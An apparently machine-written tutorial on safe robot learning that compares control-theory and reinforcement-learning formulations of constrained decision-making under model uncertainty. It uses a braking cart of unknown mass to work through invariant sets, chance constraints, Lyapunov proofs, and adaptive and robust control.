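# Safe robot learning as constrained decision-making under model uncertainty: what control theory and reinforcement learning each need to know in advance

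## What makes it hard for a robot to learn safely?

Safe robot learning studies how robots can use data to improve their own control while staying within limits that protect them and the people around them. It draws on control theory, which designs feedback for physical systems, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a numerical score by trial and error. Robots have to learn because their designers rarely have a complete model of the physics. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a load whose mass distribution isn't known beforehand. The robot's sensors may also be noisy, and it may share its surroundings with people or vehicles whose plans are unknown. Learning safely is hard because a robot gets its data by moving, and it has to move before anyone knows exactly how it will respond.

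### The feedback loop

At each time step the robot is in some state x, a list of the numbers that matter for what happens next, such as positions and speeds. A policy (control engineers say controller) turns the state into an input u, the command that goes to the motors or brakes. Reinforcement learning calls the same command an action. The dynamics f then give the next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

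Here k counts the steps and w is a disturbance outside the robot's control, such as a gust of wind or a bump in the floor. The policy receives the new state and the loop starts again. If a gust pushes the robot off course, the policy can correct for it with the next input, which a sequence of commands fixed in advance cannot do.

A cost J gives the loop a goal. It adds up, over the whole run, the quantities the designer wants to keep small, such as time, energy, or distance from a target. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. Constraints c mark the limits, written so that c ≤ 0 means the limit holds. Designers keep constraints separate from the cost because they will trade a little energy for a little time but do not want to accept a collision to save any amount of time. Methods differ considerably in how strictly they enforce constraints,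 from adding a penalty for violations to guaranteeing that the limits hold.

### A cart, a wall and a point of no return

For example, a cart rolls at speed v straight towards a wall a distance d away. Its state is the pair (d, v). Its only input is a brake, which can apply any force up to F = 4 newtons. With the brake off, the cart coasts at constant speed. The task is to stop close to the wall without wasting time, and the only constraint is not to go through it, so c = −d. The cart's exact mass m is unknown, but it is between 1 and 2 kg.

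How much room does it need to stop? Full braking slows the cart at a rate of F/m, so it comes to rest after m v / F seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero over that time, which makes the average speed v/2. Multiplying the two gives the stopping distance:

m v² / (2F)

At 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is half a metre for a 1 kg cart and 1 metre for a 2 kg cart. At 4 metres per second, these distances are four times as long, 2 and 4 metres.

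If the cart is 0.3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, it still satisfies its constraint because it has touched nothing, but no braking can prevent a crash, even if the cart has the smallest mass in the range. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the more extreme example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, and shows that the region in front of an obstacle where a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed. *Inevitable collision states* defines the same idea for robots among moving obstacles. Checking the constraints at every step is therefore not enough to keep a learning robot safe, because the check can pass when a collision is already unavoidable.

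The designer needs an invariant set, a set of states that the robot, once inside, can be kept in indefinitely. If the set also lies within the constraints, the robot can stay safe forever. For a cart of known mass, the set consists of all states in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least the stopping distance, m v² / (2F). Under full braking, each centimetre of travel reduces both distances by one centimetre, so the margin between them never shrinks. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines the set for a system with a free input by requiring that every state in it have some permitted input that keeps the system inside. The policy must still choose such an input, so a cart well inside the set will crash if the policy never brakes.

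Safety is harder to define when actions have random outcomes. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take a risk elsewhere. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, so a list of permitted states is not enough to determine it. For machines more complicated than a cart, it is also hard to work out the set of states from which failure can still be avoided. LaValle imagines an aeroplane that has flown into a cave with a network of corridors, where it may be unable to avoid a crash long before it is near any rock. Computing or approximating such sets is a research field of its own.

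When the cart's mass is unknown, its distance from the wall and its speed are not enough to determine whether its state is safe. At 2 metres per second and 0.8 metres from the wall, a 1 kg cart can stop with 0.3 metres to spare, while a 2 kg cart hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. Planning for the average mass does not help much. A 1.5 kg cart needs 0.75 metres to stop, so a policy that waits until that distance to brake will crash every heavier cart. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar counterexample, with two equally likely models and a policy that is safe under their average but unsafe when we account for uncertainty about which model is correct.

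### Noise and ignorance

The cart's designer faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is noise, which varies between runs because the floor is slightly uneven and the brake grips a little better on some runs than on others. The second is about the cart's mass, which is fixed but unknown. The designer can use data to estimate how large the noise is, but not to remove it from the next run, whereas data about the mass can narrow its range from 1–2 kg to nearly a single value. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the standard names: aleatoric uncertainty is the part that no additional information can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for instance about a model's parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) draws much the same distinction between "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty.

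A variable brake makes some stops longer than planned and others shorter, but a wrong mass estimate shifts every stop in the same direction. If the policy assumes the cart's mass is 1 kg when it is actually 2 kg, it will start braking too late on every approach, and averaging over many runs will not remove the error.

Whether variation counts as noise or as something the robot can learn depends on the model. For example, a brake may weaken as it warms up. In a model without temperature, the resulting variation looks like noise. With a thermometer and a term for heat in the model, the robot can learn much of it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model that tracks more hidden quantities can explain what a simpler one has to treat as irreducible.

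More data also doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. A coasting cart moves at constant speed whether it weighs 1 kg or 2, so its mass can't be estimated from even a million records of coasting. One second of gentle braking removes most of the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues from a toy case with this structure that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that goes away with enough data, is careless, because some ignorance survives any number of samples from the usual source but disappears with a single sample from elsewhere. Control engineers have long worked with a practical version of this. Recht (2018) points out in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that estimating a dynamical system differs from ordinary estimation because someone has to choose inputs that excite the system enough to reveal how it behaves.

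### Learning by trying

Learning and safety conflict when the robot chooses those inputs, and how hard the conflict is to resolve depends on when the robot has to be safe. A cart that hits the wall fifty times and then always brakes perfectly has a safe final policy, but it was unsafe during training. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator but damage real carts in a warehouse. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", though these requirements differ greatly in difficulty. García and Fernández mention a 2009 helicopter control contest that scored entrants only on their performance after learning. The winner nevertheless started from copies of a teacher's error-free policies, which also prevented some damage to the helicopter during learning. Brunke and colleagues require safety in both phases because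 failures during learning can damage hardware.

Safety during learning is hard because of exploration, which means taking actions with uncertain outcomes to find out what they do. García and Fernández write that most reinforcement learning algorithms begin with no outside knowledge of the task and explore at random. A common rule takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. A 1 kg cart half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second can barely stop in time. If a single random action leaves the brake off for a tenth of a second, the cart rolls another 0.2 metres and reaches the position described above, where it can no longer avoid a collision.

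Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that in such a world any mistake can eventually be undone. They note that authors tend to present the assumption as a harmless technicality, but that most physical systems violate it, since a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot return to its starting point. A novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter is more cautious than a random explorer, repeatedly lifting it just off the ground and setting it down, and trying the other controls only at heights from which switching off the engine is harmless.

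Moldovan and Abbeel allow a policy only if, whenever someone recalls the robot, it can get home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can handle. The stricter condition rules out some exploration that would have been safe. Their method also requires the robot to infer something about unvisited places from what it has already seen, because otherwise it could learn that driving off a cliff is dangerous only by doing it.

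Better algorithms may not solve the problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves negative results for learners in very general environments, without assuming ergodicity. Real robots have more structure than that setting assumes, so the results are more a warning than a limit on what a cart can do. The paper proposes handing exploration over to a mentor, who would supply the knowledge that the learner cannot safely collect.

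Control theory has its own form of the conflict. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain that estimating unknown parameters accurately typically requires inputs that keep exciting the system, while the controller is usually meant to keep it steady. They add that many adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while running, track their target well without ever estimating the parameters accurately, because they learn only as much as the task requires.

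Safety and learning conflict more in some situations than in others. If the cart brakes fully from one metre away at 2 metres per second, it stops in time whether it weighs 1 kg or 2 kg. After a tenth of a second it has lost 0.4 metres per second if it weighs 1 kg and 0.2 if it weighs 2 kg, so braking safely also reveals its mass. A light cart can then ease off the brake and stop closer to the wall. The conflict is worse when the robot has to get near the danger to learn what it needs to know, for example how a brake behaves at a speed the cart has never reached.

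### What "safe" covers

Safety has a fairly narrow meaning here. Brunke and colleagues include limits on the state, such as a car's lane, limits on the input, such as what a motor can deliver, and stability, which roughly means that the system stays near a desired state or motion, or returns to it. A drone whose corrections overshoot a little more each time is therefore unsafe, even if it hasn't yet left its permitted airspace. Schoellig and colleagues treat stability and safety as separate terms and cover both, but for a physical machine it is convenient to count stability as part of safety. García and Fernández use a still wider definition, which counts variable returns as a risk even when no robot is damaged. In an example they borrow, one policy has a slightly higher average return than another, 311 to 310, but its return can be as low as 44.

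Safety in this sense means only that the machine stays within its stated limits. It doesn't cover whether the stated task is the one people wanted, so a cart that stops in front of the wrong wall is safe, and so is a cart that never moves. Brunke and colleagues also assume that the policy has direct, though possibly noisy, measurements of the state, and they don't address the problem of perceiving the wall.

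### Two communities

Research on safe robot learning comes from both control theory and reinforcement learning. Vernade and colleagues trace adaptive control to the 1960s, when engineers in aerospace and industry needed controllers that could cope with changing dynamics, and reinforcement learning to work on neural networks in the 1980s. Control researchers tested on physical plants and wanted proofs of stability. Reinforcement learning researchers wanted high scores and tested in simulators, where failure did no harm. In 2018 Recht still called the communities "practically disjoint". *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the gap partly to subject matter, since stability hardly arises in the board games that reinforcement learning favoured. It also claims that learning from data was no part of the control tradition, which seems too strong given the history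 of adaptive control. García and Fernández reviewed safe learning from within reinforcement learning in 2015. In 2022 Brunke and colleagues reviewed both literatures in a single notation in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. By then work on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of papers to over a thousand. In 2026 Schoellig and colleagues published a tutorial marking ten years of joint sessions at the main control conference, which had included 182 papers by then.

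## How can unknown cost, dynamics and constraints be written as one problem?

Brunke and colleagues write safe robot learning as one optimization problem, in which the designer looks for the policy with the lowest cost J among those that satisfy the constraints c. The dynamics f determine how the robot behaves under each policy. Any of these three functions may be partly or wholly unknown. The problem is easiest to state by first assuming that the designer knows all three, then removing some of that knowledge.

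### The problem with nothing unknown

A run lasts N steps. The designer chooses a policy π to minimize

J = l(x(0), u(0)) + l(x(1), u(1)) + … + l(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + L(x(N))

subject to these conditions:

- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where w(k) is a random draw from a distribution W
- u(k) = π(x(k))
- x(0) is a random draw from a distribution of starting states
- c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0 at every step

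The stage cost l applies to each step, and the terminal cost L applies to the robot's final state. Both l and π may change with k, since the best input can depend on how much time is left. J varies from run to run because w does, and the designer usually minimizes its average. The formulation also allows a variance term, which penalizes erratic behaviour. The symbol c stands for a list of functions, one for each limit.

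For the cart, with steps of a tenth of a second, the dynamics are

v(k+1) = v(k) − 0.1 u(k)/m

d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1 v(k) + 0.005 u(k)/m

for as long as the cart is rolling. The stage cost can be the time each step takes, and the terminal cost the distance left between the cart and the wall. The constraints are −d ≤ 0 for the wall, and u − 4 ≤ 0 and −u ≤ 0 for the brake.

A cart can satisfy every constraint during a finite run and still be about to crash when the run ends. Suppose N is 20, so the run lasts two seconds, and the cart starts 4.3 metres from the wall and coasts towards it at 2 metres per second. At the last step it is 0.3 metres from the wall and still moving at that speed. To prevent this, the designer has to make the run long enough for the cart to stop or require the final state to lie in an invariant set.

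### The same problem in reinforcement learning notation

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward, and a transition probability T(x′ | x, u). T is the probability that the next state is x′ when the robot takes action u in state x. It replaces f and w and contains the same information.

Suppose the brake of a 1 kg cart is equally likely to deliver 10% more or 10% less force than the policy commands. From 2 metres per second, a tenth of a second of full braking slows the cart to 1.56 or 1.64 metres per second. In control notation, w is the random 10% error in force, and f computes the new speed from it. In an MDP, the entry in T for this state and action lists both speeds, each with probability one half. The conversion also works in reverse, because a computer can simulate any T by drawing a random number and using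 it to pick the next state. That random number is then w. Schoellig and colleagues therefore call the two formulations equivalent.

A reward r corresponds to the cost l = −γᵏ r, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A plain MDP matches the problem above without the constraints in its last condition. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a constraint, usually a limit on the expected sum of a safety cost.

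A designer may find prior knowledge easier to write down in one notation than in an equivalent one. In the cart's equations the mass is a single number, so a measurement at 2 metres per second can also be used to predict how the cart will brake at 4. A table of transition probabilities has a separate entry for every state and action, so a measurement for one entry doesn't help estimate any other unless the designer adds some structure.

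### Splitting each function into a known and an unknown part

To bring in ignorance, Brunke and colleagues write each function as a nominal part plus a part to be learned. For the dynamics this is

f(x, u, w) = f̄(x, u) + f̂(x, u, w)

and J and c split in the same way. The split costs no generality, because a designer who knows nothing can set the nominal part to zero.

Suppose the cart's designer uses a nominal model with a mass of 1.5 kg. The unknown part is then a correction to the speed after each step, equal to 0.1 u (1/1.5 − 1/m). Under full braking, it is about −0.13 metres per second if the cart weighs 1 kg and +0.07 if it weighs 2 kg. With the brake off, it is zero whatever the mass, so coasting data contain no information about the mass. The correction would be different if the designer had picked 2 kg, so the unknown part is defined only relative to the nominal model.

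The disturbance w appears only in f̂, so f̂ combines noise with whatever the designer doesn't know about the dynamics. Schoellig and colleagues split the designer's model rather than the true dynamics into a nominal part and a learned part. The sum of these parts can still differ from the true dynamics, so the designer has to account for the remaining error separately.

Safe learning control is then a map

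(P, D) → π

where P contains the nominal functions f̄, J̄ and c̄, and D contains the data, a list of recorded states, inputs, constraint values and stage costs. The map is an algorithm. Some designers run it between trials and others while the robot is moving.

For the cart, P contains the equations of motion with a mass of 1.5 kg, the cost, and the limits on distance and braking force. The cost and constraints are fully known, so D needs only states and inputs. The problem must also include the mass range of 1 to 2 kg. Brunke and colleagues' formula for P lists only the nominal functions, but without a bound on their error the designer can't call any braking distance safe. For example, a 10 kg cart moving at 2 metres per second would need 5 metres to stop.

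At the start D is empty, so a cautious algorithm has only P and returns a policy that starts braking 1 metre from the wall, when the cart is moving at 2 metres per second. Suppose that after a tenth of a second of full braking, the sensor shows that the speed has dropped by 0.4 metres per second. If the sensor's error is at most 0.05, the true drop is between 0.35 and 0.45. The mass is 0.4 divided by the drop, so it is between 0.89 and 1.14 kg. P excludes anything below 1 kg, which leaves 1 to 1.14. The cart is now 0.82 metres from the wall, and at the heavy end of the range it needs about 0.39 metres to stop. A policy computed from P and the new D can therefore release the brake and let the cart coast for another 0.4 metres.

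The map takes D as given, but on a real robot an earlier policy produced each record. If the robot must be safe while it learns, each of those policies must satisfy the constraints, including the first, which the designer computed from P alone.

### How strict is a constraint?

The condition c ≤ 0 at every step is the strictest of several options. Brunke and colleagues sort them into three safety levels:

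- Level III, hard constraints: c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0 at every step, whatever the disturbance.
- Level II, chance constraints: Pr(c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step, for a chosen probability p.
- Level I, encouraged constraints: either c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ ε, with a penalty on ε in the cost, or E[sum of c(x(k), u(k), w(k)) over the run] ≤ B, for a chosen budget B.

One robot can have constraints at several levels. Input limits are typically hard, since a motor can't deliver more than its maximum, while state limits may be soft.

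The quantity ε, called slack, is the amount by which the robot may exceed the limit, and it is useful when the hard problem has no solution. If the cart had to stop before a painted line instead of a wall, and was 0.3 metres from the line and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, no input would satisfy the hard constraint and an optimizer would have nothing to return. With slack, the optimizer could still return an answer. If the penalty were high enough, that answer would be to brake fully and overshoot the line by as little as possible.

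The shape of the penalty also affects whether the best solution crosses the line. Suppose each metre past the line lowers the cost by g units. With a linear penalty λε, overshooting never lowers the total cost once λ is larger than g. With a quadratic penalty λε², the total cost is lowest at an overshoot of g/(2λ), which is small for a large λ but never zero. Schoellig and colleagues state more generally that for convex problems, in which every local minimum is global, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be satisfied. They add that designers often combine the two penalties, because the quadratic one weights large violations more heavily.

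#### Per step or per run

Chance constraints are easy to misread because p applies to a single step, not the whole run. If a policy keeps each step safe with 99% probability and the steps are independent, the probability that a 100-step run has no violations is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To keep 99% of such runs free of violations, each step would need to be safe with a probability of about 99.99%.

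Independence between steps is an assumption. Even if each step satisfies the constraint with 99% probability, the share of runs without a violation could be 99%, if all the violations fall in the same 1% of runs, or zero, if every run has exactly one violation at a random step. Gusts that vary quickly are closer to the independent case. An error in the mass is closer to the case where violations fall in the same runs, because a cart that is too heavy for its policy is too heavy at every step.

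A designer who cares about whole runs can constrain them directly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint, among them the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that any step of the run is unsafe. They call it quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation they describe limits the expected number of violations instead, by means of the inequality

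Pr(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations]

It holds because a run with a violation adds 1 to the left-hand count and at least 1 to the right-hand one.

#### What a budget permits

The right-hand side of that inequality is an expected sum, the form CMDPs use. Suppose the cart's budget is 0.1 collisions per run. A crash ends the run, so each run has at most one, and the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses the same step in a proof. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten therefore meets the budget, which makes the budget a very weak requirement for a robot that works near people.

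The 99% guarantee per step allows one violation per run on average, ten times as many as this budget. A Level I budget on the number of violations can therefore be stricter than a Level II chance constraint. The levels rank only the type of constraint, so the designer still has to calculate the risk from the numbers.

A budget on the expected number of violations differs from a limit on the probability of an unsafe run when violations can repeat within a run, such as exceeding a speed limit. If a robot speeds in one run out of twenty, for ten steps each time, then 95% of its runs are clean but the expected number of violations per run is 0.5. The robot satisfies a limit of 10% on unsafe runs but breaks a budget of 0.1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cumulative cost constraint can imply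 the constraint on whole runs, but the two are not equivalent. A designer who uses the budget instead rules out some policies that would have met the probability limit.

Expected sums of safety costs remain popular because they have the same form as the reward. Wachi and colleagues explain that if the two use the same discount factor, adding a multiple of the safety cost to the reward gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that existing algorithms can handle. For this reason, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relaxes chance constraints into cumulative costs, then tightens the limits to recover the desired probability of safety up to a chosen time. Mestres and colleagues avoid this relaxation by scoring each whole run as safe or unsafe and estimating from many runs how the policy's parameters affect that score. They trained policies in simulation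 for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet all the assumptions of their theory.

The expected sum can be a weaker constraint than it looks because c can be negative. For the cart, c is −d, so every step spent one metre from the wall adds −1 to the sum, and twenty such steps would outweigh any crash. The designer has to replace c with a quantity that is never negative, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 and mention that their theory depends on this assumption.

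Discounting also makes a crash budget more permissive, because later crashes count less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so a budget of 0.1 allows a policy that crashes at step 100 in 27% of runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* shows that a discounted crash budget is exactly a limit on the probability of a crash in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. For γ = 0.99, such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, but many runs are much shorter and leave less time for a crash.

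### Which dynamics should the designer optimize over?

At every safety level, both the cost and the constraints depend on the true f. Brunke and colleagues define the goal as a policy that best approximates the true optimum, but nobody can compute that optimum without knowing the true f, so the designer needs a substitute for f. The main candidates are a single best guess, every model in an uncertainty set S, and a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible models given the data.

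| | Best guess | Worst case | Average over a posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | J under the guessed f | the largest J for any f in S | the mean of J over f |
| Subject to | c ≤ 0 under the guessed f | c ≤ 0 for every f in S | c ≤ 0 with probability at least p, over both f and w |
| Cart at 2 m/s brakes at | 0.75 m | 1 m | 0.975 m, for p = 95% |

The last row applies before the cart has collected any data. The best guess is 1.5 kg, S covers 1 to 2 kg, and the distribution is uniform over that range.

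Control engineers call the best-guess version certainty equivalence because the designer treats the estimate as certain. Schoellig and colleagues cite results showing that this can work well for linear systems with quadratic costs, where a controller built on estimated dynamics stabilizes the true system and has a bounded extra cost. They point to robust methods for cases where the errors are large. The results they cite are for a smooth cost without a wall, and near a wall a small error can make the robot crash instead of stopping.

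In the worst-case version, the worst model for the cost may not be the worst for the constraint. The 2 kg cart is the most likely to crash, but the 1 kg cart wastes the most space because it stops half a metre short of the wall. Robust MDPs, the reinforcement learning form of this version, apply the maximum only to the cost, so the designer has to include collisions in the cost for them to matter. Tube-based MPC, a standard method in control theory, combines two of the columns by minimizing the cost under the nominal model and enforcing the constraints for every disturbance in the set.

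In the posterior version, a cart that brakes at 0.975 metres stops in time if it weighs no more than 1.95 kg, which has a probability of 95%. The remaining 5% is the probability that a cart drawn at random from the assumed range is too heavy to stop in time. A particular cart's mass is fixed, so without other noise it crashes on every approach or on none, rather than on one in twenty. The 5% is too low if the real carts are heavier than the designer assumed.

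Averaging over the posterior is also different from planning for the average mass. Suppose the designer drops the chance constraint and gives a crash a price K, measured in metres of unused space. At 2 metres per second, a cart of mass m needs m/2 metres to stop. If the policy brakes at M/2 metres, carts lighter than M stop (M − m)/2 metres short of the wall, and heavier ones crash. The average cost over all masses from 1 to 2 kg is

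(M − 1)²/4 + K(2 − M)

and it is lowest at M = 1 + 2K, up to the maximum of 2. If a crash costs no more than a quarter of a metre of unused space, the best policy brakes at 0.75 metres or later, and half the carts or more crash. If it costs half a metre or more, the best policy brakes at 1 metre, exactly as in the worst case. Any realistic price for a collision is far above that, so for this cart averaging and caution lead to the same policy. The two can come apart when the range of possible models has long, improbable tails. Planning for everything in S then becomes expensive, while the average gives the tails little weight.

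According to Brunke and colleagues, a full posterior almost always requires too much computation for a real robot, so practical methods approximate it. Domain randomization is a cruder, related method. The designer trains a policy in simulation on many robots whose masses, friction and other parameters vary at random within ranges chosen beforehand. Brunke and colleagues describe these ranges as an approximation of the uncertainty set. But a standard learning algorithm maximizes the mean reward over the simulated robots, so the method is closer to optimizing for the average case than for the worst case. The ranges also come from P, without any data from the real machine.

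Data bring the answers from all the versions closer together. After the single braking record above, the mass is between 1 and 1.14 kg. For a new approach at 2 metres per second, the best guess of 1 kg gives a braking distance of 0.5 metres, and the worst case of 1.14 kg gives 0.57 metres. The difference has fallen from 25 centimetres to 7.

### When the robot can't measure its state

While Brunke and colleagues give the policy the state itself, Schoellig and colleagues add an equation for what the sensors deliver:

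y(k) = h(x(k), n(k))

Here y is the measured output, h describes the sensors, and n is measurement noise. The policy can then use y in place of x. It may also take a reference signal, such as a path to follow.

The change makes the cart's problem harder. Suppose its only sensor measures the distance to the wall, with an error of up to 1 centimetre. The policy cannot estimate speed from one reading, so it needs at least two. If they are taken a tenth of a second apart, their errors can combine to 2 centimetres, which puts the speed estimate off by as much as 0.2 metres per second. A 2 kg cart that seems to be moving at 2 metres per second may really be moving at 2.2, and its stopping distance is then 1.21 metres instead of 1. Taking the readings half a second apart reduces the speed error to 0.04 metres per second, but the cart travels a metre between them.

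A policy that uses outputs therefore usually needs a memory. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for linear systems, a long enough list of past inputs and outputs can serve as a state. In reinforcement learning, designers often give the policy every measurement they have, sometimes with a history, without knowing whether this information makes up the full state. Most of the methods Schoellig and colleagues review still assume the robot can measure its state.

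Some robots don't fit either formulation well. A walking robot's equations of motion switch each time a foot touches the ground. Soft robots can require equations that describe a continuous body instead of a short list of numbers, and delays between a command and its effect complicate even simple machines. Brunke and colleagues list all of these as open challenges. Schoellig and colleagues consider only dynamics that don't change over time, and mostly learning that takes place before the robot operates, so a brake that wears down over months is outside their main setting.

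The constraints also apply only at discrete time steps. With steps 0.1 seconds apart, a cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres between steps. In a simulation that checks for collisions only at those steps, it could pass through a post 10 centimetres thick without violating a constraint.

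## What does control theory assume, and what can it prove?

Control theorists usually start with a lot of prior knowledge and little or no data. The designer writes down equations for the robot, states how far they could be wrong, and then proves something about every robot that fits this description. Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and outside disturbances in one term, w, so one proof can cover both a gust of wind and a small error in the modeled mass. The proof can't establish whether a particular robot fits the description.

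### Lyapunov functions

Most of these proofs rely on a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that behaves like stored energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V never increases from one step to the next, a robot that starts near the target stays near it. To prove that the robot also converges to the target, the designer needs a stronger decrease condition. With the target at x = 0, it is

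V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α(|x(k)|)

where α is zero at zero and grows with the distance |x|. Schoellig and colleagues also require V itself to lie between two functions of this kind, so that a small V always means the robot is close to the target.

For a robot with a single state and the dynamics x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the policy u = −0.5x halves the state at every step. If V = x², each step reduces V to a quarter of its value, a change of −0.75x², so the condition holds. The designer only has to check one step from each state, without working out any trajectory. This can still be difficult for a complicated robot, because there are infinitely many states to check and the theorem doesn't include a method for finding V. The physical energy of a mechanical system is often a good first guess for V.

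A Lyapunov function also provides invariant sets. Since V can't increase, a robot that starts in a state with V ≤ c, for some value c, stays in such states forever. If all of these states satisfy the constraints, they form a safe set.

Now add a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction, so that x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) under the same policy. With V = |x|, the next value of V is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. This is smaller than |x| only when |x| is above 0.2, so the proof no longer shows that the robot reaches the target. It shows instead that

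|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x(0)| + 0.2

The effect of the starting state fades, leaving the 0.2, which is proportional to the largest disturbance. Control theorists call a bound of this form input-to-state stability.

If the disturbance is Gaussian noise, it has no largest value, so no policy can guarantee that the state stays within 0.2 or any other limit. Schoellig and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, requiring V to decrease on average, up to a constant. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected change in x² is −0.75x² + 0.0025. Over a long run, the average of x² is therefore at most 0.0033, or a typical deviation of about 0.06. The designer can use this bound to make a statement about probabilities, but not to guarantee a hard constraint.

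### Adaptive control

In adaptive control, the designer knows the form of the robot's equations but not all of the constants in them, such as a friction coefficient. The controller estimates the unknown constants while it runs and uses the latest estimates to choose the robot's input. According to Brunke and colleagues, the model is typically a sum of known functions, with the unknown constants multiplying one of them.

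The algebra is shortest in continuous time, which classical adaptive control often uses. Suppose the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = θx + u

where θ is an unknown constant. If θ is positive, the state runs away from zero unless the controller acts. A designer who knew θ could choose u = −x − θx, which would leave dx/dt = −x and bring the state to zero. The adaptive controller uses an estimate a in place of θ, so the state changes at the rate −x + (θ − a)x. It updates the estimate by the rule da/dt = x².

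To prove stability, the designer uses a Lyapunov function that includes the error in the estimate:

V = ½x² + ½(θ − a)²

Its rate of change is

−x² + (θ − a)x² − (θ − a)x² = −x²

The designer chose the update rule so that the two terms containing the unknown error cancel. V therefore keeps falling until x reaches zero. Nobody can calculate V, since it contains θ, but the proof requires only that V falls.

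The proof doesn't guarantee that the estimate converges to the true value. If θ = 2 and the robot starts at x = 1 with an estimate of 0, the exact solution shows x going to zero and the estimate stopping at about 2.41. Once x is zero, the term θx is zero whatever θ is, so the controller gets no further information about θ. Any estimate above 1 is enough to keep x at zero in this example. Vernade and colleagues remark that many adaptive controllers track well without accurate estimates, and this example shows why. In model reference adaptive control, a common variant, the designer specifies a stable system for the robot to imitate, which here would be dx/dt = −x.

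Stability doesn't imply that the robot stays within a given limit while it adapts. In the same example, the state first grows from 1 to 1.41 because the controller's early estimates of θ are too low, so the robot would exceed a limit of 1.2. The Lyapunov function does guarantee that x never exceeds 2.24, because V starts at 2.5. But to calculate this bound in advance, the designer needs to know how wrong the first estimate could be.

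The proof also assumes that θ is constant and that there is no disturbance. A persistent disturbance would keep pushing x away from zero, and because x² is never negative, the estimate would grow without bound. Designers often prevent this by stopping the updates when x is small or by keeping the estimate within a known range. Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to their latest observations.

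### Robust control

In robust control, the designer chooses one controller in advance and proves that it stabilizes every model in a bounded set. Neither the controller nor the set changes during operation.

Suppose a second cart has a motor that can push it forwards or backwards, and its mass m is again between 1 and 2 kg. Its task is to hold a set speed, and x is the difference between its actual speed and that speed. A force of u newtons, applied for one second, changes the speed by u/m, so

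x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)/m

With the policy u = −Kx, each step multiplies the error by 1 − K/m. A designer who knew the mass would set K = m and remove the error in one step. Setting K = 2 does this for a 2 kg cart, but on a 1 kg cart the error changes sign every second and stays the same size. With any higher K, the error on the 1 kg cart grows.

The robust choice is K = 4/3. It multiplies the error by −1/3 if the cart weighs 1 kg and by +1/3 if it weighs 2 kg, and the error shrinks more for any mass in between. The function V = |x| therefore falls to at most a third of its previous value at every step, whatever the mass in this range. This controller takes several steps to do what a designer who knew the mass could do in one, but the guarantee holds even if the load changes from step to step. The light cart is the dangerous case here because the same force moves it further, whereas the heavy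 cart is the dangerous case in front of the wall.

Checking the two extreme masses is enough because the next error is linear in 1/m. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) describes uncertainty in larger linear systems the same way, as a list of extreme models and all the models between them. For systems with many states, designers use standard methods such as H∞ control, which limits how much the system amplifies a disturbance. According to Brunke and colleagues, robust control works mostly for linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time. It extends to nonlinear systems made up of a linear model plus a nonlinear part with a known bound.

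The calculation of K does not include the motor's maximum force. If x is 3 metres per second and K is 4/3, the policy commands 4 newtons even if the motor can't supply that much. To respect limits on inputs and states, a designer needs to include them when choosing the input.

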